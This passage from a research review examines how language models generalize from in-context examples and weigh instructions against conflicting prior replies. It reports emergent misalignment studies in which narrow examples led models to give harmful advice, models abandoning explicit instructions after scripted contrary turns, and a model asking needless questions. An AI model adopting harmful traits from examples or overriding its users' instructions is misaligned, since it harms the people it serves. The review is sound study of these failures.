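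By the end of the lists, GPT-4 had produced an equivalent of the correct rule for 44% of the easier rules and none of the 78 harder ones. A Bayesian program with built-in logical concepts did so for 82% of the easier rules and 23% of the harder ones. GPT-4's rules were often long strings of features. For "same color as another object", it gave "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and not green)". This rule is written as logic but mostly lists the kinds of objects that were wudsy before, so it falls partway between a simple rule and a set of remembered examples.

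Piantadosi and colleagues found that their participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying, so we can't conclude from GPT-4's poor descriptions that people learn differently. People may also have built up lists of features as they went along.

In their last two experiments, Loo and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to make people's mistakes. They trained Gemma-7B on people's answers, then compared its answers with people's on new lists of objects. The model explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian program, previously the best account of them. Its accuracy often dropped at the same points in a list as people's did, including on objects that contradicted the most plausible rule so far. A copy trained on the correct labels was more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation.

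The model matched people just as well on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of its training. But on two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea that none of the other rules used, the training made almost no difference. Because these experiments changed the model's weights, they show that a language model can learn to use examples as people do, but not that a model without this training does so when it reads a prompt.

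### A preference for simple explanations

A rule-based learner needs an explanation that fits the examples and uses few features. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models prefer such explanations. Its problems describe an invented world of categories, leave out some facts, and report observations that the missing facts would explain. The model has to propose those facts.

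Suppose a model is told that rats and squirrels are rodents, and that several individual rats and squirrels are mammals. The rule "all rodents are mammals" explains these observations. The pair of rules "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" also explains them, but doesn't cover other rodents, such as gerbils. A model that gives the pair has a valid explanation, but one that is closer to the examples. The actual problems used made-up names such as "wumpus" so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of real animals.

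Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and as strongly correct if it matched the simplest explanation exactly. They also scored simplicity by degree, dividing the average number of times each proposed fact helps explain an observation by the same average for the simplest explanation. In one of their examples, the simplest explanation has three facts, which are used nine times in all, an average of 3. A wordier answer has five facts, which are used ten times in all, an average of 2, so its score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

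With one missing fact and a single layer of categories, all the models tested first were right more than 80% of the time by both standards. The models did much worse when several facts were missing and the categories had more layers. With four layers, every model gave a valid explanation at least 20% of the time, but almost never the simplest one. Some models repeated an observation as its own explanation, which is the narrowest hypothesis possible.

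OpenAI's newer o3 and GPT-5.4 did better. In problems with few layers, their explanations were nearly always valid but noticeably less often the simplest, and this gap remained with prompts designed to improve reasoning. So these models can find rules that fit, but they prefer the simplest one less strongly than a strictly rule-based learner would. However, the test only examined the models' explanations, not how they would treat a new case.

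### Examples that leave the rule open

More examples don't necessarily help a model choose between rules. In an example from *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they don't determine whether the answer for the United States is Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "name the capital".

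In one experiment, two Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. One pool of ten examples used sports that could be linked to their countries in several ways. The other used distinctive national or traditional sports, which pointed to a single rule. The test questions were the same for both pools.

| Number of examples | 30B model: ambiguous / identifying | 235B model: ambiguous / identifying |
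|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% / 18% | 27% / 42% |
| 4 | 15% / 41% | 27% / 54% |
| 8 | 16% / 56% | 20% / 60% |

Going from two to eight examples roughly tripled the smaller model's accuracy when the examples identified the rule, but hardly changed it when they left it ambiguous. The larger model did no better with eight ambiguous examples than with two. In a second task, matching companies with people such as their founders, examples that identified the rule again gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones, but the gap didn't grow consistently with the number of examples.

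Tong and colleagues explain this by treating the model as if it were weighing possible tasks. Each example supplies, on average, an amount of evidence α for the right task over its closest rival, and after N examples the chance of picking the wrong task shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−αN). If the rival tasks give the same answer on every example, α is zero and more examples don't help.

They checked this with small transformers that had to infer whether the task was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with numbers that wrap around after 16. Some examples, such as 0, 0 → 0, fit all three. When every example distinguished the tasks, the error fell from 50% after one example to 0.3% after 64. When only a quarter did, it fell from 66% to 5%.

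The sports test doesn't establish that the Qwen models used rules. The examples that identified the rule also featured distinctive national sports, as the correct answers probably did, so a model that went by resemblance would have benefited from those examples too. Whether the email assistant goes by rules or resemblance, ten more inside messages wouldn't help it decide what to do with an outside one.

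### Tasks, models or measures

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' reliance on different measures. MIRAGE presents models as bad at rules largely because they stated them badly, while Loo and colleagues present them as good at rules largely because they labelled objects well. The results were similar when GPT-4 had to state the rules. It correctly stated 47% of the rules for three-number lists in MIRAGE and 44% of Loo and colleagues' simpler rules about wudsy objects. In both studies, it gave correct answers more often than it stated correct rules.

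The gap hasn't disappeared in newer models. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in text adventures where the player's goal might be to defeat a castle's guardian. This takes the right weapon, whose size might depend on the guardian's class and whose colour might depend on the guardian's role. The prompt contains enough accounts of earlier adventures to identify the rule, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the player must apply the rule to a guardian with a new combination of traits. In other versions, the traits determine which extra steps the player has to take and when.

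Seven human participants beat the strongest model by an average of 13% at reaching the goal efficiently and by 30% at stating the rule. The best models came close to people in some of the games about choosing a weapon. Replacing familiar words with invented ones made little difference, so the models weren't mainly relying on associations between, say, rangers and bows. The models had more trouble inferring steps than objects, and prompts meant to encourage rule-finding didn't reliably help them infer steps.

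*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that, among models that work with images and text, those that state more accurate rules also give more correct answers. This does not necessarily contradict MIRAGE, which compares how well the same model answers and states rules. Stronger models may be better at both tasks, and every model could still answer better than it states rules.

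How models generalize also depends on the task. OpenAI's o1-mini relied almost entirely on mathematical rules in the number game, where "multiples of 5" is a familiar idea. The rules in MIRAGE are arbitrary combinations of operations that few people would have reason to name. A model can hardly use a rule it doesn't generate, and it may rely on nearby examples instead, as people do.

It is harder to say how much the newest models have changed. They find valid explanations more often than older ones, and Chan and colleagues found that larger models were more rule-based. But Liu and colleagues found that reasoning at length didn't reliably help their models recover the rule. Neither they nor Zheng and colleagues compared near and far examples, so we can't tell from their studies whether the reliance on nearby examples that MIRAGE found in GPT-4o has weakened since 2024.

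### A goal inferred from ten dialogues

In most of these tests, the model's goal is to continue a pattern correctly. But Gopher learned an unintended goal from its ten example dialogues about arithmetic, and requested a value from the user even when none was missing.

When asked to evaluate 9 − 8, Gopher replied "What's 8?", and after the user typed 8, it gave the right answer. It evidently could do the arithmetic, so the failure was in its goal rather than its ability. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of missing values from zero to three, and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. The behaviour therefore didn't depend on one unlucky choice of examples.

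Before the examples, Gopher's prompt described a computer that can evaluate expressions "involving zero or more unknown variables". This description covers expressions with no unknowns, the case Gopher got wrong. The examples didn't contradict it, because they all had at least one unknown. Gopher's behaviour followed what the examples had in common more closely than what the description allowed.

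Different examples could show whether Gopher had adopted the rule "always ask first" or was imitating the dialogues. If a developer added a few dialogues in which the computer answers sums such as 6 + 2 immediately, a model following the rule should stop asking needless questions about subtraction too, because the new dialogues contradict the rule. A model that imitates similar examples should improve mainly on sums. Gopher dates from 2021 and was not trained as an assistant, so its behaviour is better evidence that a prompt can produce this kind of failure than that current models are prone to it.

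### When narrow examples spread

An assistant can learn more from its examples than how to handle one task. Researchers first described *emergent misalignment* in models whose weights they had changed. After training on code with security flaws, the models also gave harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues found that 16 narrow examples in the prompt led to misaligned answers 1% to 24% of the time, and that larger models were typically more susceptible.

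Suppose the email assistant's prompt contains 16 messages in which it gave customers reckless financial tips, and an employee then asks it how to settle an argument with a colleague. The question shares hardly any words or subject matter with the examples. If the assistant recommends revenge, the most natural explanation is that it picked up something abstract from the examples, such as "give bad advice" or "be reckless", and applied it to a new subject. It would then have generalized as a rule-based learner does, by using one feature of the examples and ignoring most of the others.

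The low rates make this less certain. An assistant that had fully adopted the rule "give harmful advice" should have followed it nearly every time, but at least three-quarters of the answers were still acceptable. Similarity can also produce low rates on unrelated questions. Suppose the harmless answers a model learned in training count for 10 units of similarity on any question. If each of the 16 examples has a similarity of 0.5 to a new financial question, they contribute 8 units, and the chance of a harmful answer is 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. If each has a similarity of 0.05 to an unrelated question, the chance is 0.8 ÷ 10.8, or 7%, within the range that Afonin and colleagues found.

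When training on harmful data seemed to change a model's character in general, the misbehaviour was still tied to the kind of data that had caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the misbehaviour fades as questions become less like the training data. It compared the internal activity that each question produced in the original model with the average activity for the training data, and used the difference as a measure of distance. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, questions further from the training data led to less harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order, and 0 no relationship). Rewriting the data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

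Li, Dai and colleagues gave four models prompts containing eight malicious answers to open-ended questions and found an average correlation of +0.43, with values from about 0 to +0.77. When they instead instructed the models to be evil, the average was −0.08, again with large differences between models. They conclude that harmful training data doesn't simply give a model the kind of evil persona that a prompt can produce.

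The distances in this test were measured from the insecure code used in training, not from the eight examples in the prompt, so the test would have missed any fading of the misbehaviour with distance from those examples. The examples also covered a variety of open-ended questions instead of one narrow subject. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the effect that Afonin and colleagues found depends on similarity. Nor can we conclude that models generalize from weights by similarity and from context by rule, which would be the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found in small transformers.

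Afonin and colleagues propose another explanation, which is that training encourages models both to give safe answers and to continue in the manner of the context, and these two aims conflict. They found that telling models to put safety first reduced the misbehaviour, and telling them to put the context first increased it. Their explanation also fits the finding that larger models are more susceptible, if those models are better at following patterns in their context.

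The conflict can explain how often the model follows the context, but not how it interprets it. When the employee asks about the argument, "follow the examples" could mean giving financial tips, writing in the same style, or giving bad advice. Only the last leads to misalignment, so the model must have extracted that trait from the examples in some form. The instructions may have changed how strongly the model acted on the trait without affecting how it inferred the trait.

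Harmless examples would help to separate the two. Suppose the 16 financial tips are sound but unusually pessimistic, so that copying their tone doesn't conflict with safety. If the assistant also becomes pessimistic about the argument, traits can spread without such a conflict. If pessimism spreads much more often than recklessness did, safety training probably suppressed the recklessness. The researchers would also need questions that vary in how closely they relate to finance, because a trait adopted as a rule should appear in advice about an argument or a holiday about as often as in advice about a pension.

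## When an instruction and the examples disagree

Suppose the email assistant's prompt tells it to escalate all outside mail, but the conversation already contains ten replies in which it answered outside mail itself. Conflicts like this can arise whenever a model makes a mistake and the mistake stays in its context. Testing a model on them shows how much weight it gives the instruction relative to the examples, which a test with examples alone can't show.

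People struggle with this conflict even when it is milder than in the experiments described here, where the examples break the rule. In Allen and Brooks's study, all the practice animals followed the rule, but resemblance to those animals still misled participants.

### One instruction against fifty replies

Camassa and Shiller gave 13 models an instruction at the start of a conversation, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU" instead. Finally, they asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or continued the pattern. The models hadn't written the inserted replies, but nothing in the conversation indicated this.

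In five conditions the model had to give the same output whatever the question. In eight others it had to carry out a task. For example, the instruction was to translate each question into Russian while the scripted replies translated into French, or to write JavaScript while the replies used Python. Each model completed every condition at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions per length.

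The table, based on the paper's main results, shows how often selected models followed the instruction on average and how many scripted replies it took before each model followed it half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed outputs: average / replies needed | Tasks: average / replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / never | 70% / 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% / 50 | 57% / 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% / 16 | 67% / 22 |
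| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% / 8 | 62% / 16 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% / 1 | 57% / 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% / 1 | 4% / 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% / 1 | 32% / 6 |

Short conversations count heavily in the averages because six of the 12 lengths had eight scripted replies or fewer. A model that always followed the instruction at those six lengths and never at longer ones would average 50%. Across all 13 models, the average was 27% for fixed outputs and 43% for tasks.

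More capable models weren't reliably better at following the instruction over the examples. On fixed outputs, neither scores on a hard science test nor scores on an instruction-following test significantly predicted how long a model kept following the instruction. On tasks, the correlation with instruction-following scores was 0.55, just short of significance (p = 0.052).

Later training seems to matter more. Camassa and Shiller compared three stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. After training on sample conversations alone, it followed the instruction 4% of the time on tasks. Further training on which of two replies is preferable raised this to 22%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise it further. The improvement was largest when the instruction conflicted with a single scripted reply, rising from 30% to 94%.

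### What the instruction asks for

Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 49% of the time on average on fixed outputs, but the rate varied widely between instructions. It complied 87% of the time when told to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" and the example replies said the opposite. When the instruction and the replies were swapped, so that it was told to say that it hated being helpful or that the earth was flat, it complied only 6% of the time. This 81-percentage-point gap was the largest of any model. The figures imply that it followed the neutral instruction, "USA" against "EU", about 60% of the time.

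The average gap on fixed outputs was only 12 points, and several models showed almost none. On the tasks about liking or disliking helpfulness, Claude Opus 4.6's gap shrank to one point. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, followed the instruction to sound unhelpful 51 points more often than the opposite instruction.

The 6% figure may be weak evidence about learning from examples. When a model is told to claim that the earth is flat, both the scripted replies and its training favor answering that it is round. Every conversation in the main experiment contained at least one scripted reply, so there was no baseline for how often Claude Opus 4.6 would have rejected the instruction without any examples.

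### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers helped considerably in the two models Camassa and Shiller tested. GPT-5.2 averaged 17% on fixed outputs without reasoning and 64% with a medium amount of reasoning. On tasks, it rose from 57% to 92%. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on tasks. The 17% figure for GPT-5.2 comes from their comparison of reasoning settings, but their main table gives 10% for nominally the same setting.

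Hermes-4's written reasoning shows that it failed in different ways. In one conversation, after 43 French replies, its reasoning was that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake and wanted French. In another, its reasoning was that its programming must prevent it from saying that it hated being helpful. In a third, its reasoning identified the earlier "EU" replies as wrong and called for "USA" in every answer from then on, but it still answered "EU".

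Models also predicted poorly whether they would follow the instruction. Llama 3.3 predicted it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but then followed it 93% of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of following the instruction fell from 41% to 14% after it made a prediction, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will handle a conflict just by asking it.

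### Repeating a word and translating a sentence

Most models held out longer on tasks than on fixed outputs. Unlike a fixed output, a task requires the model to attend to the question and give answers that vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these two differences in a follow-up with three models.

One new condition asked the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the scripted replies always said "economics". Following this instruction requires attention to the question, but the answer is a single word. Two other conditions asked for a few sentences on a fixed topic regardless of the question. One asked for geography and had scripted replies about animals, and the other reversed the topics. These answers vary but are unrelated to the question.

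| What the instruction asked for | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word every time | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One word that classifies the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Sentences about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Original tasks, on average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Gemma and GPT-5.2 resisted the pattern much better when answers varied, and attention to the question made little difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of robustness, possibly because the parts of a model that copy earlier text can easily copy a single repeated word.

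Llama 3.3 did the opposite. It followed the instruction almost perfectly with single words but only 51% of the time with varied sentences. The researchers treat it as a partial exception because it had too little room to improve, but that doesn't explain the drop. Llama 3.1 also did better on fixed outputs than on tasks. Two models therefore support the explanation, and at least one other contradicts it.

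Translating a new sentence is better evidence that a model has learned a general goal than repeating a word. A model that says "EU" after twenty replies of "EU" may just be repeating the last answer. But in the conversation where Hermes-4 followed the examples instead of the instruction, no earlier reply contained the French for "How many teeth does an adult human have?", so it must have learned something more abstract from the examples, such as "translate into French".

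Hermes-4 may not have abandoned the instruction entirely. The instruction was to translate into Russian, and the scripted replies were also translations. Hermes-4 still translated and changed only the language. Scoring each answer as following either the instruction or the examples misses this kind of compromise.

Even the French answers don't show whether the model generalized by rule or by similarity. The test question came from the same collection of short factual questions as the scripted ones, so "always translate into French" and "respond as in the most similar earlier turns" would both produce French. Telling them apart would require a request unlike the scripted ones, such as a long email to translate. The experiment is a good test of whether the model follows the instruction or the examples, but it only partly shows how the model generalizes from whichever it follows.

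### A definition and a later sentence

In those conversations, the examples showed the assistant disobeying. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) found in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* that far less contrary evidence can reverse an instruction, even when none of it shows disobedience.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was told to interpret one word as another, for example to read "letter" as "mouse", and then to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural completion ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

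Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one sentence between the redefinition and the question, without explaining its relevance. The sentence related to the instruction in one of four ways. The table adapts their example to a single redefinition, in which "letter" means "mouse".

| Relation | Intervening sentence | What it suggests | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter" means mouse | Almost none |
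| Contradicting | "She mailed the mouse" | "Mouse" means letter | Reverses it to "mouse" |
| Competing | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" still means mouse | Reverses it to "mouse" |
| Compatible | "She mailed the letter" | "Letter" still means letter | Makes "letter" less likely, but still preferred |

The same sentences had little effect without a redefinition, so the model's answer depended on how the sentence related to the instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treated the redefinition as evidence it could revise in light of later evidence, rather than as a fixed rule. They found the same general pattern on a subset of 56 pairs with four other wordings of the instruction.

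A simpler explanation, that the model reuses whichever word it has just seen, can't account for all the results. It would produce both reversals, since "mouse" appears in the contradicting and competing sentences, but the compatible sentence contains "letter" and made "letter" less likely. Goworek and Dubossarsky say their results don't identify the process responsible.

The reversals also may not count as disobedience. The instruction was about how to read a word, but the test measured which word the model would write. Being told to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't require the model to write "letter" when it means a mouse, so going back to "mouse" after a competing sentence uses that word normally is compatible with the instruction. With only one model and 30 words, the study is best taken as a demonstration that a single sentence can have this effect, not an estimate of how often it does.

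Both studies also placed the instruction first every time. A model that gives more weight to recent text would produce some of the same results even if it treated instructions and examples alike. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found a strong effect of order when two instructions conflicted. It placed the instructions inside realistic material for an AI agent, such as an operator's prompt, a user's request, a file and saved notes. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking mode.

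### Instructions against trained habits

An instruction can also conflict with habits a model learned in training, even when the context contains no examples. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) asked Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to do familiar tasks the wrong way: choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

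The failure rate is the share of items on which the model still gave the ordinary correct answer when the instruction asked for something else. It covers only items that the model answered correctly under the usual instruction. The table shows five of the nine datasets.

| Material | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 96% | 98% | 81% | 25% | 4% |
| School science | 80% | 92% | 36% | 20% | 1% |
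| Film reviews | 94% | 84% | 37% | 50% | 9% |
| Financial news | 98% | 94% | 33% | 57% | 2% |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith) | 61% | 22% | 20% | 5% | 18% |

The smallest models nearly always did the usual task, and the largest one rarely did. The trend wasn't perfectly regular, and medium-sized models were very sensitive to wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% across three versions of the instruction, but the standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so the average describes none of them well.

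Larger models also did better on *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a set of 1,012 questions whose instructions go against the conventions of training, such as asking for code without comments or for deliberately wrong answers. Models that reason before answering usually beat their non-reasoning versions. On the English questions, Qwen3 235B scored 54% with reasoning and 40% without. In the Question Correction category, however, reasoning lowered its score from 35% to 6%.

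Larger models are thus better at overriding habits stored in their weights, but they may not be better at resisting patterns in their context. On fixed outputs, Camassa and Shiller found that Qwen3 235B followed the instruction 1% of the time and Qwen3 30B 4%. Those models are older than the ones Farajidizaji and Raina tested, and the tasks are different. Still, a model that can ignore its habits on request may not be able to ignore its own earlier mistakes.

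Neither study of habits shows whether the models had extended them by rule or by resemblance. A small model that picks the right option when told to pick a wrong one may have learned "choose the correct answer" as a rule, or it may be responding to a prompt that looks like thousands of exams in its training data. If resemblance is the cause, putting the same question in an unfamiliar format should reduce the failures.

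### When giving way makes sense

A model may have a good reason to depart from an instruction. A human assistant who was asked for Russian translations but had supplied French ones 43 times without complaint might reasonably decide that the client wanted French. Hermes-4 came to this conclusion in one of its conversations.

A formal version of this idea treats each example as evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a language model's behaviour as a belief that it updates with each example, though repeated examples count for less and less. Applied to a conflict with N scripted replies, the model gives

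log-odds of following the instruction = b − g × N^(1−α)

Here b is the initial confidence in the instruction, g is the weight of the first contrary reply, and α is the discount for repetition. With b = 4, g = 1 and α = 0.5, the chance of following the instruction is 95% after one reply, 88% after four, 50% after 16 and 12% after 36. Even a careful reader would eventually switch under these assumptions, so switching is a sign of failure only if b or g is unreasonable. If a model drops to 50% or below after one reply, g is at least as large as b, so the model gives one unexplained reply at least as much weight as an explicit request. That weighting is hard to defend, and four of the 13 models showed it on fixed outputs.

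People and models also use context to fill in what an instruction leaves out. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a speaker tells a builder how to arrange coloured blocks. If the speaker asks for "two blocks" without naming a colour, the natural guess is the colour of the last structure. With a speaker for whom such guesses were always right, three models made them in 89% to 98% of these cases.

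Interpreting instructions sensibly also means noticing when such guesses stop working. A speaker called Literal Lisa left out the same kinds of information, but the natural guess was right only a third of the time. In one version of the game, the builder earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 to ask a question. If p is the chance of guessing right, guessing is worth 20p − 10 points on average and asking is worth 5, so asking is better whenever p is below 75%. An ideal builder would soon learn to ask about all 12 of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of the reliable speaker's.

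No model came close to this. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 asked each about 9, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none. Yet when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave noticeably lower ratings with Lisa. The relevant evidence affected their ratings, but they didn't use it appropriately when asking questions. This weakens the idea that models follow examples over instructions because they have carefully worked out what the user wants.

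The cooperative reading also fits Bila and colleagues' game better than it fits the conflict experiment. "Two blocks" leaves out details that the builder has to fill in, whereas "answer every question with USA" leaves nothing to fill in.

Other results count against it as well:

- If yielding came from careful thought about the user's wishes, more reasoning shouldn't make models so much more obedient, but it did in both models that Camassa and Shiller tested.
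- A user who asked for Russian might plausibly be happy with French, while it's hard to see why anyone would want "EU" as the answer to everything. Most models nevertheless gave way sooner on fixed outputs.
- In a smaller test, the instruction warned that the researchers had written the replies themselves and that the model should still do as asked. The replies then carried no information about the user's wishes. Gemma-3 12B improved from 14% to 54% and GPT-5.2 from 73% to 90%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3 even fell from 100% to 52%, although there were just 15 trials per conversation length.

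Conflicts between examples suggest the same thing. When Jiao and colleagues corrupted a single demonstration, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58. The models still did worse with seven correct examples and one wrong one, even though one odd example out of eight is much more likely to be a mistake than a statement of what the user wants. On an arithmetic task, 81% of the Qwen3-4B answers that the corruption changed from right to wrong followed the corrupted rule.

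OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that a model should obey user and developer instructions except in specific categories such as harmful requests. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, summarizes how to settle conflicts between instructions with equal authority: explicit instructions outrank implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later instructions outrank earlier ones. An explicit request for "USA" should therefore prevail over anything implied by a run of "EU" replies.

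It is therefore sometimes reasonable for a model to follow the examples instead of the instruction, particularly after many varied replies that the user seems to have accepted. But this doesn't explain well why some models abandon a clear instruction after one or two repeated words.

### A test of both source and mode

A better experiment would make the instruction conflict with the examples and also withhold a combination of features, so that one answer shows both which source the model followed and how it generalized from that source. Earlier studies include parts of this design. Yang and colleagues' prompts, for example, define each word ending and withhold one combination, but the definitions and examples agree.

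In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models examples that fitted two features equally well, such as positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews. They then added an instruction naming the feature to use. When the instruction named the less conventional feature, the newer model's use of it rose from 31% to 55% on average, but the instruction made no real difference to the older model. Strong preferences, such as classifying reviews by sentiment, were hard to overcome. Because both features fitted the examples, the study didn't test instructions that contradict them.

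A combined test could use the email assistant. The instruction says "archive all outside mail", but in the scripted replies the assistant answers inside messages with and without attachments and escalates outside messages without attachments. The assistant then receives its first outside message with an attachment. If it archives the message, it is following the instruction. If it escalates the message, it is following the examples by the rule that only the sender matters. If it answers, that suggests it was swayed by the message's resemblance to the inside messages with attachments.

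The researchers should also test a new outside message *without* an attachment. If the assistant escalates this message but archives the one with the attachment, the examples have overridden the instruction only for cases that closely resemble them. If the examples had replaced the instruction with a rule about senders, the assistant would escalate both messages.

The generalized context model gives a rough prediction of the results. Suppose the prompt repeats each kind of example five times, and the instruction counts as much as two identical examples of archiving. As in the earlier calculation, one version of the assistant attends equally to the sender and the attachment, so each mismatch reduces similarity to 0.2. The other attends almost entirely to the sender.

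| New outside message | Attention | Archive | Escalate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attachment | Equal | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| With attachment | Equal | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| Without attachment | Mostly on sender | 28% | 70% | 3% |
| With attachment | Mostly on sender | 32% | 65% | 3% |

An assistant that attends equally to the sender and the attachment follows the instruction twice as often when the message has an attachment, because the contrary examples are less similar to that message. For an assistant that attends mostly to the sender, the attachment makes little difference. The two assistants archive messages like the examples at almost the same rate, 24% or 28%, so an experiment that used only such messages couldn't distinguish them.

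Several precautions would make the results easier to interpret. The replies should vary in wording so that the model can't continue the pattern by copying a phrase. The instruction should come before the examples in half the prompts and after them in the rest. Sender and attachment should swap roles across prompts, in case the model tends to follow one of them regardless of its role. Some prompts should use invented categories, since training already affects how models respond to strangers and confidential files.

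An instruction about outside mail could itself draw attention to the sender and make the assistant look more rule-based. The researchers could check this with an instruction that mentions only attachments.

Finally, the user could thank the assistant after each scripted reply in some conversations and complain in others. A model that infers what the user wants should follow the examples instead of the instruction much more often after thanks than after complaints, while one that only continues a pattern should follow them about equally often in both cases.

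## What happens inside the model

Behavioural tests can't always distinguish a model that applies a rule from one that compares new cases with its examples, because both can give the same answers. Researchers have therefore looked inside language models for the components that produce those answers. Some components copy from similar passages earlier in the text. Others encode the task in a form that still works when the examples are removed. The first kind looks like generalization by similarity and the second like a rule, but neither match is reliable.

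### Changing a model's activity

A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads do part of this by bringing in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the list at the final position.

Recording this activity shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts with two conflicting instructions, such as one asking for at least ten sentences and another for fewer than five. A simple classifier, given the model's activity before it wrote anything, could predict fairly well which instruction it would obey. Zeng then tried to make the model favour the higher-ranking instruction by adding a pattern derived from the same activity. On a question about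 the capital of China, the pattern tended to shorten the answer even when the higher-ranking instruction asked for a long one.

In a causal intervention, researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether its output changes. They can disable a head by removing its output or replacing it with an average (ablation), or copy a head's output from one prompt into another (patching). Suppose the email assistant reads two prompts that differ only in whether the last sender is inside or outside the company. If copying one head's output from the outside prompt into the inside prompt makes the assistant escalate, that head carries information that affects the decision. That information could still be either a rule about senders or a resemblance to earlier outside mail.

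### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a document mentions "Mr Okafor" and later contains "Mr" again.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Okafor" now contains a record that "Mr" came just before.
2. At the second "Mr", the induction head compares the current word with these records and attends to "Okafor", where the record matches.
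3. The head copies what it finds there, which makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes one of the two heads as writing and the other as reading. Researchers identified this two-head circuit in 2021. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads drive in-context learning. In small models, the heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using long contexts, and disabling the heads reduced that improvement.

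Induction heads are a plausible basis for generalization by similarity. If a head matched emails by resemblance instead of by identical words, it could find the earlier message most like the new one and copy what the assistant did with it. Exact matching can't do this, because a new email rarely repeats an old one word for word.

Even literal copying involves more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in each of eight small models. This significantly reduced copying in three, but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 models. Disabling the part of the same layer that processes each position separately reduced copying at least as much.

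### Function vectors

In 2023 two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, independently found that they could extract a task from a model's activity and insert it elsewhere. Todd's group called the extracted pattern a function vector. For a task such as naming capitals, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model many prompts with examples such as "Japan → Tokyo" and "Chile → Santiago". For the prompts it answers correctly, record each head's average output at the final position.
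2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Choose the heads with the largest effects across many tasks and add up their averages for this task. The sum is the function vector.

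The third step gives the causal effect of a head h:

effect(h) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output of h replaced by its task average) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

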